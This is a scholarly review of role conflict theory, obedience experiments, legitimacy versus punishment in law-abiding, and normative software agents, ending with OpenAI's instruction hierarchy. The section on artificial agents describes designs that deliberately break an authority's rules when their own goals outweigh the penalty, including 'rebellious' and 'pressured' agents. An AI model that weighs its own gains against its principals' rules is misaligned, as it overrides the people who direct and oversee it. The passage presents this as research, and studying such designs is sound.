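None of the models includes the incumbent's own opinion. A superintendent who thinks teachers deserve 8 per cent has a reason to recommend it whatever the board and the teachers say, and may therefore be inclined to judge the teachers' demand legitimate. The legitimacy model would then correctly predict the choice, even though the superintendent's opinion had produced it.

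Rinehart tested something close to this by asking the recruits which view they would like each audience to hold. In three of the five situations, their preferences were strongly related to what they expected to do, and in the other two the relationship was not statistically significant. In all five, legitimacy and preference together were more closely related to expected behaviour than legitimacy and penalties together.

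Preferences may matter most to people who have not yet faced the consequences of acting on them. Ehrlich, Rinehart and John Howell gave the questionnaire again to the 55 recruits who had finished training and spent six months on the job. By then, legitimacy, sanctions and the related measures predicted the troopers' choices better than preference did in all five situations. The superintendents were already doing the job when Gross and his colleagues questioned them, so their preferences may have mattered less than the recruits' did at first, but the researchers did not ask about them.

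## 1975 to 1992: objections, a three-step revision and a formal generalisation

Gross and his colleagues left the superintendents' own opinions out of their models, so they could say little about conflicts between one other person's expectation and the role holder's own. For example, a supervisor may want an accounts clerk to pay an invoice without a receipt when the clerk thinks that clerks should never do this.

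In *Role Conflict between Supervisor and Subordinate* (1976), the Dutch psychologist Evert van de Vliert ranked disagreement with one's direct supervisor about one's own duties among the most important role conflicts in organisations, and found it surprising that so few people had studied it systematically. He collected data on what causes these disagreements and which considerations subordinates base their actions on.

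These conflicts are useful for comparing rights with penalties. The clerk may feel guilty about paying, but guilt is treated here as part of legitimacy, so the clerk's own expectation carries no penalty. The supervisor can usually impose one. If the clerk also thinks the supervisor has no right to ask for this payment, the clerk's own expectation is the legitimate one, while the penalty comes from the supervisor. Cases 6 and 11 in the 1958 theory have this structure.

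The clerk's opinion of the payment may shape the judgement of legitimacy, just as the superintendents' opinions may have shaped theirs. A researcher would therefore have to ask about the opinion and the judgement separately.

### Trying choice first

Van de Vliert objected in 1975 that Gross and his colleagues had not really verified their theory. A high rate of correct predictions is good evidence for a theory only if its rivals would have predicted something else, and the only rivals in the 1958 study were simpler versions of the same theory. Van de Vliert later proposed another theory in *A Three-Step Theory of Role Conflict Resolution* (1981), in which people consider four responses in a fixed order: choice, solution, compromise and avoidance.

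The incumbent begins by looking for a reason to prefer one demand. If only one is legitimate, or only one has a penalty behind it, or one has both advantages, the incumbent meets that demand. If the two are level on both counts, there is no such reason, and the incumbent looks for a solution. The natural reading of "solution" is a way to remove the incompatibility. A superintendent whose board will spend only enough for a 3 per cent pay rise might find a state grant to cover the rest of the teachers' 8 per cent. If there is no grant, the superintendent tries a compromise of about 5 per cent, and avoids the decision only if that fails too. (Three yes-or-no decisions are enough to separate four responses, since avoidance is whatever remains.)

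Van de Vliert supported this with a reanalysis of five surveys. In most of the conflicts, only one demand was legitimate, backed by sanctions, or both, so choice was the most common response. Compromise and avoidance appeared only when the demands were equal in both legitimacy and sanctions.

The 1958 theory predicts compromise or avoidance more often than that. Eight of its 48 predictions have someone compromise or avoid although the demands are not level:

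| How the two demands differ | Cases | Who compromises or avoids in the 1958 theory | Response in the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both legitimate, one penalty strong | 2 and 3 | The moral person compromises | Choice |
| Neither legitimate, one penalty strong | 14 and 15 | The moral person avoids both | Choice |
| Both penalties strong, one demand legitimate | 5 and 9 | The expedient person compromises | Choice |
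| One demand legitimate, the other with the strong penalty | 6 and 11 | The moral-expedient person compromises | Choice |

The most striking change is in cases 14 and 15. In the 1958 theory, the moral superintendent refuses two illegitimate demands whatever the threats. In the revision, a strike threat from one side counts as a difference between the demands, and so as a reason to choose the demand it backs. The revision no longer includes anyone who refuses on principle. It may well describe most people realistically, but it would poorly describe anyone who would rather take the penalty than meet an improper demand.

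### Whether the revision still needs orientations

In the first three rows of the table, one demand is ahead on either rights or penalties and level on the other. Anyone who gives any weight to both will prefer that demand, so the researcher does not need to know whether the person is moral or expedient. The same is true when one demand is ahead on both.

In cases 6 and 11, by contrast, one demand is more legitimate and the other carries stronger sanctions. The order of the steps implies that the superintendent will choose one of them, but a researcher still needs to know the superintendent's orientation to predict which.

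Orientation thus matters in only two of the 16 cases, instead of nine. But in these two, a legitimacy-first rule and a sanction-first rule lead to opposite choices, so the revision does not settle the main question.

Taken literally, van de Vliert's order also makes an odd prediction when neither demand is legitimate and neither penalty is strong. The 1958 theory predicts that everyone will avoid both demands in this case, but under van de Vliert's order the superintendent would look for a solution and then a compromise before ignoring both groups. Most people would presumably ignore them straight away.

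The revision does not explain the responses of Murton's college presidents either. They mostly rated the two demands as equal, which under the revision gives no basis for choice, yet their most common response was to act for the board. To account for this, the theory would have to measure rights and penalties by degree, and reordering the responses would not help.

### How often rights and penalties conflict

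The surveys show that people usually choose one demand over the other. This need not mean that they prefer to choose, since two demands may rarely be equally strong.

Suppose half of all demands are legitimate, half carry a strong penalty, and these properties are unrelated to each other and to those of the competing demand. The two demands will then be equal in both legitimacy and penalty in 25 per cent of conflicts. In another 62.5 per cent, one demand will be ahead on at least one of these and behind on neither. In the remaining 12.5 per cent, only one demand will be legitimate and only the other will carry a strong penalty. So even if people chose one demand over the other only when it was clearly ahead, choice would still be the most common response.

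The figure cannot exceed 12.5 per cent if the properties are unrelated and both demands come from the same mix. It is lower if, for example, nearly all demands are legitimate, because conflicts between a legitimate and an illegitimate demand are then rare. In practice it is probably lower too, because rights and the power to punish tend to go together, as they did in the ratings by Rinehart's police recruits. With a correlation of 0.5 in the example above, the right and the strong penalty are on opposite sides in only about 3 per cent of conflicts.

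The Massachusetts study could have covered at most 420 conflicts, and 3 per cent of 420 is about 13. This figure is only an illustration, since the superintendents' actual mix of rights and penalties was certainly different. But it suggests that a researcher who wants to compare the two motives has to look for such conflicts deliberately or create them in an experiment.

### From two demands to any number

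Both the 1958 theory and the revision deal with two demands at a time, but a superintendent often faces three or more groups that all want different things. The Finnish philosopher Martti Kuokkanen worked for several years on extending the theory to such cases, beginning with a short monograph, *Scientific realism and social psychological theorizing* (1987). *A generalization of the role expectation conflict theory with a methodological analysis*, published in the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology* in 1992, gives the fullest mathematical treatment. It allows more than two incompatible demands and derives the theory from four axioms.

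The four responses in the 1958 theory correspond to the four possible groups of demands the incumbent can act on: the first only, the second only, both, or neither. Extending the theory to three demands gives eight groups, because the incumbent can meet any one demand, compromise between any two, compromise among all three, or avoid them all.

Three short rules, worked out here from the 1958 table and not taken from Kuokkanen's axioms, reproduce all 48 predictions and apply to any number of demands:

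- The moral person does something for every legitimate demand and nothing for the others.
- The expedient person does something for every demand that carries a strong penalty. If there are none, this person acts like the moral one.
- The moral-expedient person counts points as before, one for legitimacy and one for a strong penalty, and does something for the demands with the highest score, or avoids them all if none has any points.

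In each rule, if only one demand qualifies, the person meets it in full, and if several do, the person compromises among them.

Each demand has four possible descriptions, so *n* demands give 4ⁿ cases. Many of these differ only in which audience makes which demand. The table also shows the number of cases when such duplicates are counted once, and how many of the 4ⁿ cases depend on whether a right outweighs a strong penalty.

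| Demands | Possible responses | Cases | Cases without duplicates | Cases where a right and a strong penalty compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 35 | 50 |

A right and a strong penalty compete only if no demand has both, at least one has only the right, and at least one has only the penalty. With three demands, there are 3³ = 27 cases in which no demand has both. Eight of these have no demand with only the right, and eight have none with only the penalty. The case in which every demand has neither is in both groups, so 27 − 8 − 8 + 1 = 12 cases remain. These are 19 per cent of the 64 possible cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for two demands. If all cases were equally common, a study of three-way conflicts would therefore be better for comparing the two motives, although it would need more people. With three orientations, the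 64 cases give 192 predictions. Even 420 conflicts would provide only about two per prediction, or seven if duplicate cases were counted once.

### A third demand on the pay rise

In the earlier example, the superintendent's board has a right to its 3 per cent but would not punish a refusal, while the teachers have no right to 8 per cent but would strike if refused. Now the town's finance committee asks for a pay freeze. At first the superintendent thinks the committee has no right to set teachers' pay and does not expect it to act on a refusal, so its demand changes nothing. The moral superintendent recommends 3 per cent, the expedient one 8 per cent, and the moral-expedient one a figure in between.

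Suppose instead that the committee has a right to be heard on the budget and will cut the superintendent's other programmes if refused. Its demand now has both a right and a strong penalty behind it. The moral superintendent compromises between the committee and the board, at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. The expedient superintendent compromises between the committee and the teachers, at between 0 and 8 per cent. The moral-expedient superintendent gives the committee's demand two points and the other two demands one each, and recommends a freeze.

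This last result is surprising because the teachers are still threatening to strike and the board still has its right, yet a superintendent who was giving something to each of them now gives nothing to either. The prediction depends only on how the scores compare, not on how much harm each refusal will do. Van de Vliert's revision, extended in the same way, would predict that all three superintendents recommend the freeze, since one demand is clearly ahead.

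The expedient superintendent causes a different difficulty, because a compromise between nothing and 8 per cent could easily be 3 per cent, which is what the board asked for. A researcher who looked only at the recommendation would conclude that this superintendent had sided with the board, even though the board's demand had played no part in the decision. This cannot happen with two demands, because nobody asked for a figure between them. With three demands on one scale, a researcher would have to find out why the superintendent chose the figure.

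The prediction can also depend on how the researcher counts demands. Suppose the finance committee withdraws and parents ask for 8 per cent, like the teachers. The parents have a right to ask but no power to punish. If the researcher treats the parents, the teachers and the board as making three demands, each has one point, and the moral-expedient superintendent compromises. If the researcher treats 8 per cent as one demand, the parents' right and the teachers' strike give it two points against the board's one, and the same superintendent recommends 8 per cent. Counting one demand seems more sensible here, because a single recommendation would satisfy both groups.

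Some three-way conflicts do not fit any of the eight responses. Suppose the board, the parents and the teachers each want one of the superintendent's two free evenings. The superintendent can fully satisfy any two groups but not all three. Meeting two demands and refusing the third is neither a choice of one demand nor a compromise in the original sense, so the theory would need a separate category for it.

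### What the proofs establish

The 1992 article proves that the four axioms are consistent, meaning that they can all be true together, and independent, meaning that none follows from the others. Because they are consistent, they never require a superintendent both to compromise and to avoid every demand.

The moral person's rule requires doing something for every legitimate demand and nothing for an illegitimate one, and these two requirements are independent. A superintendent who gives every group a little meets the first but breaks the second, while one who ignores everybody meets the second but breaks the first whenever any demand is legitimate. Evidence that superintendents respect legitimate demands is therefore not yet evidence that they resist illegitimate ones.

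The article also proves that the generalised theory is testable in principle in three well-defined situations, and that the 1958 theory is a special case of it. Neither result shows that people behave as the theory predicts. The second makes the generalisation easier to refute, because wherever the 1958 predictions are wrong, the generalisation is wrong too. Murton's presidents therefore count against both theories, and van de Vliert's surveys would too if people really do choose in the situations where the original theory predicts that they will compromise or avoid.

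Kuokkanen's other work on the theory belongs to structuralism, a school in the philosophy of science that describes a theory as a family of related structures and studies how they fit together. In *Structuralism as a Method of Theory Construction* (1989), he arranged role conflict theory as a "theory-net", in which a general core branches into more specialised parts. He returned to role conflict theory in *On the structuralist constraints in social scientific theorizing* (1993) to study constraints, the conditions that link different applications of the same theory. One constraint in physics, for example, is that an object should have the same mass in every experiment.

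A natural constraint on role conflict theory is that a person should have the same orientation in every conflict. Without it, a researcher could wait to see a superintendent's decisions, then call him moral in a dispute over pay and expedient in one over the budget. The 16 cases and four responses give 64 combinations, and the theory allows 16 of them for a person whose orientation is known. If the researcher can pick the orientation afterwards, the theory allows 27. Someone who responded at random would then appear to confirm the theory 42 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent.

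Kuokkanen argues that constraints work like higher-order laws and that conceptual arguments alone cannot justify them. If so, researchers cannot simply define orientation as stable. They have to test whether people are consistent, as Stouffer and Toby believed and Miller and Shull doubted. The disagreement matters less for van de Vliert's revision, which needs an orientation only when legitimacy and sanctions conflict.

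By the 1980s, doubts extended to the whole approach to which the theory belonged. In *Recent Developments in Role Theory* (1986), the social psychologist Bruce Biddle placed the 1958 study among the founding works of organisational role theory, which explains behaviour at work by the expectations attached to people's positions. He criticised this approach for seeming to assume that organisations are rational and stable, and that every conflict inside them is a conflict between roles. A dispute over teachers' pay, for example, is also about money, and the board and the teachers would still have it if they agreed completely about what a superintendent ought to do.

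## Research on obedience and law: does a right to command outweigh the threat of punishment?

At work, a legitimate demand rarely conflicts with one backed by a strong penalty, so researchers can learn little from surveys of employees about which people put first. Researchers outside role theory separated legitimacy from punishment more cleanly. Stanley Milgram removed the penalty but kept the authority in place. Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton classified people's reasons for obeying immoral orders, and Tom Tyler compared how well legitimacy and expected punishment explain why people obey the law.

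### Orders without penalties

In Milgram's experiments, which began at Yale in 1961, a volunteer acted as "teacher" and gave a "learner" what seemed to be an electric shock for each wrong answer. The shocks went up in steps of 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor who felt nothing, and an experimenter told the teacher to continue whenever he hesitated. Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, although they would have kept their pay and faced no punishment if they had refused. The teacher faced a role conflict within a single position because, as Milgram described it, the experimenter and the learner made competing demands and the teacher could not satisfy both.

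The result suggests that many people will obey someone who seems entitled to give orders, even without a threat of punishment. But participants who refused still had to face the experimenter's displeasure, which is a mild sanction. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines the results of 21 versions of the experiment. The number of participants who went to 450 volts was 25 of 40 when the experimenter stayed in the room, 9 of 40 when he left a telephone number and went away, and 15 of 40 when he left recorded instructions. His right to give orders presumably did not change when he walked out, so some of the obedience probably came from the discomfort of refusing him to his face.

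### Two experimenters who disagree

In another version, two experimenters of similar age and height, both in grey coats, took turns giving the instructions. They agreed until 150 volts, when the learner first protested strongly. One then told the teacher to stop and the other told him to go on. Of the 20 participants, one had already stopped, 18 stopped at once and one stopped a step later.

Milgram concluded that contradictory orders from equal authorities paralyse action. Some participants tried repeatedly to find out which experimenter was senior. This fits van de Vliert's idea that people look for a reason to choose before they try anything else. The 1958 theory fits less well, because it predicts that everybody will compromise when both demands are legitimate and neither carries a strong penalty (case 4), perhaps by continuing with weaker shocks.

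However, one experimenter had ordered the teacher to stop, and the learner wanted him to stop too. The other experimenter had equal authority but was alone in wanting him to continue. Most participants presumably also disliked giving the shocks. The experiment therefore can't show whether people freeze when two commands are equally legitimate or use something else to choose between them. A harmless disagreement, such as whether to read a list of words forwards or backwards, would be a better test, because participants who froze would stop reading while the others would pick a direction.

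Haslam and colleagues also include a second part of this version, which Milgram's description leaves out. In it, 4 of 20 participants went to 450 volts, still far fewer than with a single experimenter. The researchers' estimates, which allow for other differences between the versions, imply that the disagreement cut the odds of full obedience by about 87 per cent, though this figure depends on only 20 people.

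An experimenter's authority also depended on his position in the experiment. In one version, the two experimenters tossed a coin, and the loser took the learner's seat. At 150 volts he demanded to be let out, but 13 of 20 participants went on shocking him to the end on his colleague's orders, about the same proportion as with an ordinary learner. Milgram thought that a slight advantage in authority gives one person complete control, but the advantage was not decisive for the seven participants who stopped early. When an ordinary man gave the orders and the experimenter sat in the learner's chair, all 20 participants stopped at the experimenter's first protest.

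Haslam and colleagues doubt that legitimacy matters as much as earlier accounts suggest. When the experimenter left and a supposed fellow volunteer took charge, 11 of 20 participants went to 450 volts. But the experimenter had authorised this man to choose the shock levels, so participants may well have thought his orders legitimate. In a similar version, he had no such authority and only suggested levels, and 4 of 20 went to the end. Haslam and colleagues attribute this low figure to the lack of a direct order. But the man also lacked authority in that version, so either difference could explain the result.

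### A penalty on the other side

None of these versions threatened the teacher with a strong penalty for obeying. Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, added such a threat by telling half of their 40 Polish participants that they would later swap places with the learner, who could then take revenge. The experimenter had the authority and the learner had the power to punish, much as in case 6 of the 1958 theory. Eighteen of the 20 participants who expected to swap obeyed every order up to 150 volts, where the researchers ended the experiment for ethical reasons, compared with 17 of the 20 who did not expect to swap.

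Of the obedience experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing a right to command against a penalty, and the right clearly outweighed the penalty. But the groups were so small that the result does not rule out the threat lowering obedience by about 15 percentage points. Participants may also have hoped to escape the shocks by answering correctly when their turn came. Grzyb and Doliński describe an earlier, unpublished American experiment in which Constanzo made the same threat to students and also found no significant effect. Of the students who expected to swap places, 7 of 48 refused to continue, compared with 11 of 48 who did not expect to swap.

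It is less clear that participants obeyed because they believed in the experimenter's right to command. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 of Milgram's recordings. Participants, acting as teachers, had to follow five steps for each shock, such as reading out the question and announcing the voltage. Those who went to 450 volts broke this procedure in 48.4 per cent of the sequences, often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that the science meant to justify the shocks had broken down, and that the experimenter may have coerced people by silently letting this happen.

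Stress could explain the mistakes equally well. Participants who eventually refused broke the procedure less often while they were still complying (30.6 per cent), but they stopped before the later stages, when mistakes were more common. The participants' explanations are mixed. The Psychologist reports that in interviews with 46 obedient participants, just under 60 per cent said they had been following instructions, while 72 per cent said the learner had come to no real harm. Participants who believed the learner was unharmed had little reason to treat his protests as a serious demand.

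### Fear, loyalty and values

Kelman and Hamilton's *Crimes of Obedience* (1989) is about people who act immorally on a superior's orders. Its main example is the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed unarmed women and children in Vietnam. According to Tyler's review, *The Social Psychology of Authority* (1990), the book distinguishes three orientations. Rule-oriented people obey to avoid punishment, role-oriented people obey to uphold their social role, and value-oriented people want to uphold the values behind the rules.

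The rule-oriented person is close to the expedient type in the 1958 theory, but the moral-expedient type has no counterpart, and the moral type has no single one. Suppose a school board tells its superintendent to falsify attendance figures but does not threaten punishment. A role-oriented superintendent might comply because superintendents are supposed to carry out the board's instructions, while a value-oriented one would refuse because falsifying records is wrong. The 1958 theory could class both as moral, since "a right to expect" may refer to the board's general right to give instructions or to its right to give this one, as with the order to wash patrol cars.

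Kelman and Hamilton's results also suggest a different way of dividing people. They surveyed 990 adults across the United States about My Lai, and in a second study asked people in Boston about other cases. Rule-oriented people, who obey from fear, and role-oriented people, who obey from loyalty, were both more likely to deny that subordinates are responsible for what they do under orders, although the 1958 theory would put them in opposite groups. Value-oriented people leaned the other way, but not by a statistically significant amount.

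However, the orientations explained very little of the variation in people's views. The surveys also measured opinions about responsibility, not behaviour. Many of Milgram's participants disapproved of what they were doing and did it anyway, so people's views about who is responsible may be a poor guide to what they will do. Hamilton and Sanders (1995), in *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, later extended the approach to jobs, with samples in Washington, Moscow and Tokyo, but they too asked people to respond to stories about wrongdoing.

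Tyler also cautions that people may cite orders to excuse something they did for other reasons. Some of the officers at My Lai seem to have been ambitious and eager to please their superiors, rather than reluctant men who felt bound to obey. The superintendents' accounts of their own choices are open to the same doubt.

Kelman and Hamilton also concluded that people challenge an authority mainly when they can turn to another authority of at least equal standing. Religion has often been that other authority when people have resisted the state. Milgram's experiment with disagreeing experimenters fits this conclusion, since participants largely stopped obeying the order to continue once an experimenter of equal standing opposed it.

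### Obeying the law in Chicago

Tyler's book, *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), compares legitimacy with punishment more directly. According to Hamilton's *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991), Tyler's study began with telephone interviews of a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984, and 804 of them answered again a year later. Interviewing the same people twice makes it easier to tell whether a change in someone's views came before or after a change in behaviour. It also allowed Tyler to study the effect of personal dealings with the police or courts, which 652 people reported in the first round and 291 in the second.

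Tyler found that people's decisions to comply depended mainly on whether they thought the act itself was wrong and whether they thought the law was legitimate. Expected punishment mattered much less. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than people's morals, but this does not mean that legitimacy matters more. Separating legitimacy from moral judgment was an advance on the 1958 theory.

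These results seem to contradict the Massachusetts study, in which sanctions predicted choices better than legitimacy did. Both findings could be right, since the superintendents probably knew what penalties to expect, while drivers who park illegally often get away with it. Punishment may also have more effect than its small weight in the Chicago results suggests. If nearly everyone expected the same risk of a fine, that risk could restrain them all without explaining any of the differences between them.

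### Does legitimacy cause compliance?

People who think the law is legitimate may obey it for that reason, but the correlation between legitimacy and obedience has other possible explanations. Someone who often breaks the law may come to believe that the police have no right to interfere, and a cautious person may tend to both respect the police and keep out of trouble. Interviewing people twice helps test the first explanation more than the second. Hamilton warned that several causal models can fit the same data, and that Tyler's findings from the repeated interviews were the ones most in need of replication.

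The later dispute has mostly been about where legitimacy comes from. Tyler found that it depends heavily on whether people think the authorities follow fair procedures, for example by letting them give their side of the story. If so, police officers who treat people fairly should get more compliance. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, return to their 2017 objection that research had not plausibly shown this. They accept that people who feel fairly treated tend to see the police as more legitimate, and that people who see the police this way tend to comply. But they see a lack of evidence that a policy that makes officers treat people more fairly will make those people more law-abiding.

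Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments and other causal studies from different fields provided enough evidence to go ahead with reforms, according to an abstract in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2017). Nagin and Telep reviewed newer studies in 2020 and still found the causal evidence lacking. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* makes a similar criticism and adds that a tactic that gets people to comply may still be morally wrong.

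Researchers can randomly assign how an officer treats people, but not how legitimate those people then think the officer is, so it is hard to isolate the effect of legitimacy even in an experiment. In a doctoral thesis, Posch addressed this problem using statistical methods from epidemiology, a randomised trial of police encounters in Scotland and several online experiments, and concluded that fair treatment plays a central causal part. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the online experiments used volunteers recruited through crowdsourcing sites, and the results may not apply to people the police stop in the street.

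Tyler studied compliance with one authority rather than a choice between two. Because the law has both a claim to obedience and penalties behind it, the people he studied in Chicago didn't have to choose between obeying a legitimate authority and avoiding punishment. Suppose a court orders an employee to hand over documents that her employer has told her to keep confidential. She may ordinarily obey the law because she thinks it legitimate, but if she thinks the court and her employer both have a right to make their demands, legitimacy gives her no reason to prefer either. She may then obey whichever can hurt her more.

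## 1999 to 2026: rules written for artificial agents

The designer of a software agent can decide how much legitimacy and punishment matter to it, whereas Tyler had to work out from interviews how much they matter to people. In the late 1990s, computer scientists began to design agents that would trade, search databases or share work with agents belonging to strangers. They expected these agents to be subject to norms, which are rules about what an agent ought to do, often backed by punishments or rewards.

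López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004), in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, gave three reasons not to use the simplest design, an agent that always obeys norms. A norm may conflict with the agent's own goals, the norms of one society may conflict with each other, and an agent may belong to several societies at once. An agent can obey a norm at the expense of its goals, but it cannot obey two incompatible norms, so the designer has to give it some way to choose between them.

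### Agents that can break a rule

Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000), in *Deliberative Normative Agents*, argued that "intelligent" violation of norms can be useful. Their agent treats a norm as a meta-goal, a goal about its own decision-making. A norm against late delivery, for instance, would affect which jobs the agent takes on, which plans it considers and which plan it picks. López y López (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, gave an example of justified violation in which a robot lawnmower has a norm to avoid lakes but must veer towards a lake to avoid hitting a child.

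An agent that may refuse a norm also needs to know when nobody had the right to issue it. López, Luck and d'Inverno list the grounds for rejection that earlier researchers had proposed:

- The issuer is not an authority.
- The matter is outside the authority's competence.
- The agent is not under that authority.
- The context is wrong.
- The authority is serving a personal interest.
- The norm does not benefit the group.

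Gross and his colleagues had covered all of this with one question about "a right to expect". A trooper ordered to wash a clean patrol car could object that the order benefits nobody, but not that the commander lacks the authority to give it.

López y López and colleagues thought this list too strict for general use. A business owner, for example, issues rules to make a profit, and employees accept them as long as they want to keep their jobs. Their own agent adopts a new norm if the norm applies to it, a recognised authority issued it, and the agent has a reason to stay in the society. One reason to stay is that another member could harm one of the agent's important goals if it left. Fear can therefore keep an agent under an authority, even though the agent judges each norm by whether the authority had the right to issue it.

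### Putting obligations and desires in order

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) made the agent's priorities explicit. Their agent has four components, beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, which give BOID its name. Each component contains conditional rules, and the agent's type is the order in which the components overrule each other. Of the 24 possible orders, they considered only the six in which beliefs come first, because an agent whose desires overrule its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. They call an agent "social" if its obligations overrule its desires and "selfish" if the reverse is true.

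The agent starts with what it observes and applies one rule at a time. At each step it applies the highest-ranking rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion does not contradict anything it has already settled. Suppose it wants to smoke in its office, where smoking is forbidden. A social agent applies the obligation first and decides not to smoke, so it can no longer apply the desire. A selfish agent applies the desire first and decides to smoke despite the obligation.

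This looks like the difference between the moral and expedient superintendents, but BOID does not represent penalties separately. A fine affects the agent's choice only if the agent wants to avoid it, and that desire is one among many. A selfish agent may break a rule because somebody has threatened it or because it wants a cigarette, whereas the expedient superintendent responds only to the threat.

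The agent's type also does not settle a conflict between two obligations. In an example that Broersen and colleagues borrow from earlier work, Al is obliged to do a task for Bob and an incompatible task for Chris. He should also tell Bob if he is not going to do Bob's task. A social Al puts obligations before desires, but this does not help him choose between Bob and Chris.

Al could rank the obligations individually. If Chris's task ranks higher, Al chooses it over Bob's and only then considers the duty to tell Bob. But that duty ought to affect the choice. Bob's task may be trivial, while failing to tell him may give Al a reputation for being unreliable. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete courses of action before it selects one. In the terms of the 1958 theory, both demands are legitimate and the harm to Al's reputation is the sanction, so the agent needs a way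 to break the tie.

### A purchasing agent under pressure

*Constraining autonomy through norms* (Luck, d'Inverno and López y López, 2002) introduced a set of strategies that agents could use to decide whether to comply with a norm, based on their motives for obeying. López y López's thesis describes nine such strategies. The "social" agent obeys every norm it has adopted, for the norm's own sake. The "fearful" agent obeys any norm that carries a punishment, even if the punishment would not affect its goals, and the "greedy" agent does the same for rewards. The "rebellious" agent refuses every norm. The "pressured" agent compares what it would lose by obeying with what it would lose by being punished, and the "opportunistic" agent compares what it would lose by obeying with what it would gain from the reward. The other three strategies depend on what other agents have done.

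Suppose a school district uses a pressured agent to buy supplies. The agent has three goals, each rated by importance: keeping its access to the supplier database (8), delivering the current order by Friday (5) and staying within the month's budget (3). The finance office, which has authority over purchases, issues a norm requiring the agent to collect three quotes before it buys anything.

If collecting quotes would delay the order until Monday, the agent loses a goal worth 5 by obeying. If the office would punish a refusal by cutting off access to the database, the agent would lose 8 by refusing, so it collects the quotes and misses the Friday deadline. If the office would only impose a fine that puts the agent over the month's budget, refusing would lose it 3, so it buys at once and accepts the fine.

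Now suppose the order is not urgent, and collecting quotes would not hinder any of the agent's goals. The agent obeys if either punishment applies, but still refuses if neither does. López y López sees no point in complying in this case, and notes elsewhere that norms require extra computation.

The table compares this agent with three others from the thesis. The social-selfish agent obeys every norm that does not hinder its goals. If a norm does hinder them, the agent weighs its gains and losses.

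| Situation | Social | Fearful | Pressured | Social-selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes cause delay, refusal costs database access | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Quotes cause delay, refusal brings a fine | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses | Refuses |
| No delay, refusal brings a fine | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| No delay, no punishment | Obeys | Refuses | Refuses | Obeys |

The social agent is close to the moral superintendent, who meets legitimate demands whatever the penalties. The pressured agent resembles the expedient superintendent except in the last row. When neither side can penalize them, the expedient superintendent does what the board has a right to ask (case 8), while the pressured agent does nothing. The social-selfish agent matches the expedient superintendent better, since it too falls back on legitimacy when obeying does it no harm.

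The moral-expedient superintendent weighs rights and penalties on the same scale, but no agent in the table does. Each agent checks whether a recognised authority issued a norm before adopting it, and does not consider authority again. The social agent then obeys, the fearful one checks for a punishment, and the other two consider the effects on their own goals. In the thesis, an agent can also adopt another agent's goal when that other agent could harm it, so a threat from someone without authority can still influence it. López y López treats this as a different kind of power from an authority's right to punish.

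The match is also loose because the 1958 theory compares two demands with each other, whereas López y López's agent compares each norm with its own goals. Suppose a headteacher who also has authority over the purchasing agent orders it to buy today, while the finance office still wants three quotes. A social agent accepts both norms. The formula that then updates its goals removes old goals that the new norms hinder, but it does not remove one new goal for conflicting with the other. The agent ends up with two goals that it cannot achieve together, and the strategy includes no compromise.

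López y López also simulated societies of social, selfish, social-selfish and rebellious agents. In societies with only one type of agent, social agents did better than selfish ones, and rebellious agents achieved the fewest of their goals because none of them did what the others depended on. In mixed societies, rebellious agents did best by taking advantage of the others' obedience, even though the simulation applied every punishment. This last result probably depends on the set-up, because the program drew punishments at random from the same list of goals as the norms, so a punishment was not necessarily worse than obeying.

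Researchers are still building agents of this kind. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026) describes an agent that can either add buying a ticket to its travel plan or knowingly travel without one after considering the possible fine.

### OpenAI's chain of command

The companies that make language models have mostly tried instead to keep the model's own gains and losses out of the decision. A language model receives text from several sources. A business that builds a product on the model usually writes standing instructions for it, and the person using the product then types messages. OpenAI calls the business the developer and the person the user.

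OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive in the Model Spec, its public description of how the models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, every policy in the Model Spec and every instruction has an authority level, and if two conflict, the model should follow "the letter and spirit" of the one with the higher level. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels in the December 2025 version as root, system, developer and user.

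The same ranking includes limits on what people can ask. Hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, are at the root or system level, where neither developers nor users can override them, so the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb. But OpenAI ranks some of its other policies below users' instructions. The model should not normally be abusive, but if a user asks it to "roast" them, it should generally do so. OpenAI wrote both rules, so an instruction's authority does not depend only on who wrote it.

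Outside these limits, the default is to obey. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since superseded, the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as it safely can.

A further rule settles conflicts between instructions at the same level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the second version, which has also been superseded, summarises the rule as favouring explicit instructions over implicit ones, and then later ones over earlier ones. Favouring the later instruction is sensible when one person changes their mind. But suppose the chair of a school board and the teachers' leader share a conversation with a model. The chair asks it to draft a report recommending a 3 per cent pay rise, and the leader then asks it to recommend 8 per cent. Both are users,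 so the model should recommend 8 per cent, and go back to 3 if the chair repeats the first request. The outcome depends on who spoke last rather than on who has a right to decide teachers' pay or who could punish a refusal.

The developer can prevent this by writing in the standing instructions that the chair decides pay. The model then has a basis for following the chair's instructions on pay over the other person's, although it still has to identify which of them is typing.

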